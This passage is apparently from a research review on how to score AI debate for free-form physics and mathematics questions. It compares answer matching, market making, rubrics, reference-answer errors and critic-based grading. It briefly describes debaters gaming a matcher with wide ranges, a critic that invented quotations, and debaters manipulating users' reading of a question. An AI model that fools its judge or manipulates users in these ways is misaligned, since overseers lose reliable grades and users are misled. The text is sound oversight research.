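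*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 50 unpublished physics problems. To avoid comparing formulas, the researchers added numerical values to each problem that had a formula as its answer, so that the AI agent had to calculate a number. Numbers still depend on conventions, though. After the final runs, the researchers found that two problems had left a convention open, and they changed the grading key to accept the agents' choices.

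Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a language model reads the question, the reference answer and the new answer and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. They compared this with other methods on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check reliably. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's π,

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

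where *P*ₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two graders agree on 90% of answers and each marks half of them right, π is 0.8.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 matches the answer to a reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, matches the answer to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
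| The tested model judges each listed option separately | 0.43 |
| The tested model picks one of the listed options | 0.26 |

On the filtered questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, recent models matched answers to the reference about as reliably as human graders. But the researchers did not test answers written to fool the matcher. Debaters are trying to win, so one might write "between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³ eV" in the hope that the range includes the reference answer.

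Answer matching also works poorly when a question has many right answers. Both 10⁻³ eV and 10⁻⁴ eV correctly answer the question about the two states, but a matcher should not treat them as the same answer. A better reference for that question would be a condition, such as "well above 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV", because a grader can check any value against it.

### Verdicts for answers that may both be right or wrong

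When the debaters write their own answers, the judge must be able to rule that both are correct or that neither is. How the two answers are related determines which verdicts make sense.

| Relation between the answers | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|
| The same answer in different words | Both, neither |
| Different answers to a question with one right answer | A only, B only, neither |
| Different answers to a question with many right answers | Both, A only, B only, neither |

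The judge can also give each answer its own probability. For the two debaters above, a well-informed judge might give 95% to A's answer and 90% to B's. These probabilities add up to more than 100% because both answers can be right.

Separate probabilities change the debaters' incentives. If each debater is rewarded according to the probability of their own answer, B loses nothing when A's answer is accepted, and has little reason to look for mistakes in it. Rewarding each debater for how far their answer's probability exceeds the other's gives B that reason, but B then also gains by attacking A's answer even though it is right.

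It is hard to train a model on a judge's verdict that neither answer is right. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said it was still "a little bit underexplored" how a judge should choose between two wrong answers in a way that improves the model. Suppose the debaters give the wrong answers 10⁻⁸ eV and 10⁻¹¹ eV. Declaring the closer one the winner rewards a false answer, but rewarding neither gives the model no signal that one was closer.

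### Market making

Market making, Hubinger's alternative to debate, needs no list of answers. *AI safety via market making* (2020) describes the training procedure, in which one model acts as the market maker and another as its adversary:

1. The market maker predicts what a human judge will believe about the question at the end of the process.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to make the judge believe something as different as possible from that prediction.
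3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.

After training, the user asks the market maker a question and takes its prediction as the answer.

Suppose an untrained market maker predicts that the judge will settle on a threshold of 10⁻⁸ eV for telling the two states apart. The adversary points out that the shorter-lived state alone has a width of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ eV, and the market maker raises its prediction. Over many questions, the market maker learns to expect such objections and predicts the higher value from the start. A misleading argument should have little effect, because the market maker also learns to expect the argument that exposes it.

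Michael and colleagues note two differences between their debates and Hubinger's market making. Their judge considers only two answers, and their debaters try to win by the end of the debate, while Hubinger's adversary tries to cause the largest change on its current turn. They suspect neither difference matters much once models are trained. If debaters learned to write their own answers, debate should settle on the same answer as market making. If the judge model also learned to anticipate its final verdict, the debaters' goal would roughly match the adversary's.

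*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a version in which an automated market maker sets a price for each of several propositions, and language models buy or sell according to the probability they assign to each one. A price of 0.9 for "10⁻³ eV is enough" works like a probability of 90%. Each proposition has its own price, so the market can accept several answers or none.

Market making lets the judge give a richer verdict, but it doesn't establish which answers are correct. The market maker learns to predict what a person will end up believing, and that belief may be false. Researchers still need to know the right answers to measure how often it is false.

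### Partly right answers

Some wrong answers come from work that is almost entirely correct. Ansari and colleagues describe a question that asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that appear in calculations with Feynman diagrams. In all four attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals and answered about 0.09 instead of 192. An answer key gives this answer no credit, although a debater defending it could truthfully support every step but the last.

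A rubric gives credit for separate parts of an answer. *PRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on physics research, has the grader mark each subtask true or false and name one main type of error, such as a wrong concept or a calculation slip. If finding each symmetry factor and adding them up were four equal subtasks, the answer above would score 75%.

Partial credit could help with Michael's problem of two wrong answers, because a debater who scored 75% could beat one who scored 25% without the judge calling either answer correct. But three correct intermediate steps don't help a user who needs the final number. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) therefore combines weighted scores with blockers, which are items an answer must satisfy however many points it earns elsewhere.

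### Where the truth comes from

However the judge expresses a verdict, researchers need something to compare it with. Every common source of truth makes mistakes.

| Source of truth | Works best for | Measured problem |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Programs | 171 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench had broken tests |
| Exact or rule-based matching | Grids, numbers and formulas | On two physics benchmarks, 88 of 130 questions marked wrong had correct answers that the grader missed |
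| A model that matches answers to a reference | Short answers with one right value | On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the grader was at fault on 4 of 98 questions marked wrong, and the question or reference on 86 |
| Rubrics | Long answers and research tasks | One task's original paper scored 50% on the rubric items that applied to it |
| Experts | Questions that experts can work out | Several expert solutions in *TheoPhysEval* contained errors |

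These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show where each tends to fail. Rule-based graders often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Models that match answers to a reference rarely make this error, but any mistake in the question or reference carries over into their grades.

The physics figures in the second and third rows come from Ansari and colleagues, who had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six benchmarks. Of 308 apparent model errors, the experts traced 194 to faulty questions or reference answers and 95 to graders. Only 19, or 6%, were the model's mistakes. On four of the benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so those reviews don't measure how often graders accept wrong answers. That rate matters just as much when researchers want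 to know whether an advocate fooled the judge.

*FrontierPhysics* tested its rubrics on the papers and manuscripts that task authors supplied as references. Many scored 100%, but some failed a required item, including one with full marks on its weighted items. Either the references that failed don't meet the task's requirements, or the rubric requires something a good answer doesn't need. A judge scored against such a rubric could lose points for accepting the task author's own work.

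### When the model is right and the reference is wrong

Mistakes in the reference solutions matter more as models improve. Chandra and colleagues at first thought GPT-6 Astra had got several of their problems wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts had corrected their solutions, Astra's answers to all of these problems proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

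A simple calculation shows why this happens with strong models. Let *p* be the share of questions that a model really answers correctly, and let *e* be the share of those correct answers that the reference wrongly rejects. If the reference never accepts a wrong answer, the share of rejected answers that are actually right is

*pe* / (*pe* + 1 − *p*).

The table uses an error rate of 5%. The last column shows how many of the supposedly wrong answers a perfect judge would appear to catch. A perfect judge accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one.

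| Model's real accuracy | Rejected answers that are actually right | Wrong answers a perfect judge appears to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 93% |
| 90% | 31% | 69% |
| 98% | 71% | 29% |

If the model were 98% accurate, a perfect judge would look easy to fool. Measures that weight the detection of wrong answers separately, such as macro-F1, would be distorted most. An answer key accurate enough to test debate with a weak advocate may therefore be too unreliable to test it with a strong one.

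Strong models can help repair reference solutions. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the problems and official solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad before using them as a test. The model found several errors, which the researchers confirmed.

If experts correct the answer key by rechecking only the answers on which the model and the reference disagree, they will miss any mistake that both share. The corrected key will then favour the model, which is a particular problem if that model is also an advocate in the experiment. If experts also rechecked a random sample of the agreements, they could estimate how common shared mistakes are.

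### Treating an answer as correct until someone refutes it

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading without reference answers by counting an answer as correct if no critic can convincingly refute it. A critic must point to specific evidence, called a witness, that a person or a weaker model can check without following the whole solution.

In the question about the two states, a critic could refute the answer 10⁻⁸ eV by dividing *ħ* by 2 nanoseconds. This gives an energy width of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ eV, which is larger than the proposed difference. The judge only has to check one division and know what the width means.

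An answer fails if a critic proves that it contains an error or shows that it is too obscure to check. If a critic proves that the question itself is defective, the researchers discard the question. Minor faults, such as inconsistent notation, don't count against an answer.

The researchers tested the method with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and answered it. Every other model could criticise that answer, and the question stayed in the test only if the answer withstood criticism. The other models then answered the question, and the model that wrote it accepted or criticised each answer. A panel of models ruled on disputed criticisms, and people with advanced degrees decided the cases where the panel was not unanimous.

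To look for wrong answers that had survived, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions. It found contradictions within 160 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models.

This test sets only a lower limit on the number of wrong survivors. Two models that make the same mistake agree with each other, so the comparison can't detect the mistake. Strong models may contradict each other less because they are usually right, because they share mistakes, or both.

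Marro and colleagues also checked whether models could criticise answers better than they could write them. GPT-5.4 judged only 15.7% of GPT-3.5's answers to be right but agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's verdicts on other models' answers. This supports debate's premise that finding a mistake can be much easier than solving the problem.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether adjudicators can recognise a false objection. The panels unanimously upheld 566 criticisms of answers and unanimously rejected only 10, so an adjudicator who upheld every criticism would have matched these verdicts 98% of the time. Critics trained to win may raise many more false objections, like the critic in the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, which invented quotations.

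False objections also limit how many critics the method can use. Suppose seven critics examine an answer independently. If each has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake, a wrong answer survives less than 1% of the time. But if each also has a 2% chance of getting a false objection upheld, the group rejects about 13% of right answers.

The method may work well for ranking models, since its rankings in the experiment correlated strongly with results on three mathematics competitions (Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). It is less suitable for scoring a debate, because both the debate and the score would depend on critics. If the debate's critic and the scoring critics missed the same error, the judge would accept a wrong answer and be scored as correct. Researchers would still need some questions with independently known answers to measure how often this happens.

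Some questions also have no short piece of evidence that shows an answer is wrong. A faulty proof may contain one step that a critic can point to, but a bad forecast about a public policy may not. Marro and colleagues tested only mathematics and warn against extending the method to subjective or contested questions.

### Questions with no official reading

Even a badly worded multiple-choice question has an official answer, and the judge can try to guess what its author meant. Benchmark authors can also repair the question. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, one question about the lowest energy of a magnetic system did not specify which of two standard conventions to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so the experts added the missing definition.

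The right reading of a question depends on what the user needs. An energy difference of 5 × 10⁻⁶ eV is enough to separate the two states by textbook standards, since it is more than ten times their combined width. But that answer won't help a user whose spectrometer can't resolve differences below 10⁻⁵ eV, and a debater who knew about the instrument would give a larger value.

Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could learn about the user from a profile, infer the context, or ask questions before they commit to an answer. This creates a new way to manipulate the judge. A debater could persuade the user to accept a reading of the question that suits the debater's answer but harms the user's interests.

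There is also no obvious way to score the result. In his talk, Michael described one gap between what people ask for and what they want, and another between what they think they want and what they would want after reflection. One possible test is to ask users afterward whether the process helped them understand what they really wanted. Michael acknowledged that manipulated users could also say yes, so this test would be much weaker than an answer key.

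### Asking only whether an answer is correct

An experimenter can turn any written answer to a free-form question into a yes-or-no question, as proposer-critic debate already does. For example, "What energy difference would separate these states?" becomes "Is 10⁻³ eV a correct answer?" Exactly one of the options, "yes" or "no", is right, so it may seem that free-form questions don't need a replacement for the answer key.

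This keeps much of the convenience of fixed pairs. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 100%, so the scoring formulas for two answers still work. The judge doesn't need a verdict of "both" or "neither", because two right answers can each get a "yes" in separate sessions. The experimenter also doesn't have to write a plausible wrong answer.

But a "no" identifies the right answer only when the judge is choosing between a fixed pair. Rejecting 10⁻⁸ eV leaves every other value open, so another answer has to be proposed, and the judge has to assess it in a new session. Comparing several candidates this way also requires the judge's probabilities to be consistent across sessions.

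The experimenter can also no longer control how often each verdict is right, so a judge who always says "yes" to a strong model will be very accurate, as happens in open consultancy.

Models that judge answers are often too ready to accept them. When Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judge answers to GPQA and MMLU-Pro questions without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted. These mistakes are especially harmful in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that faulty reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

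The yes-or-no form also leaves ambiguity and partial credit unresolved, because the judge still has to decide which convention applies and whether one wrong step is enough to reject an answer. To score the judge's verdict, the experimenter has to know the right one. A short calculation provides it for the two quantum states, but for a question that nobody can work out, the yes-or-no version is just as hard to score as the original.
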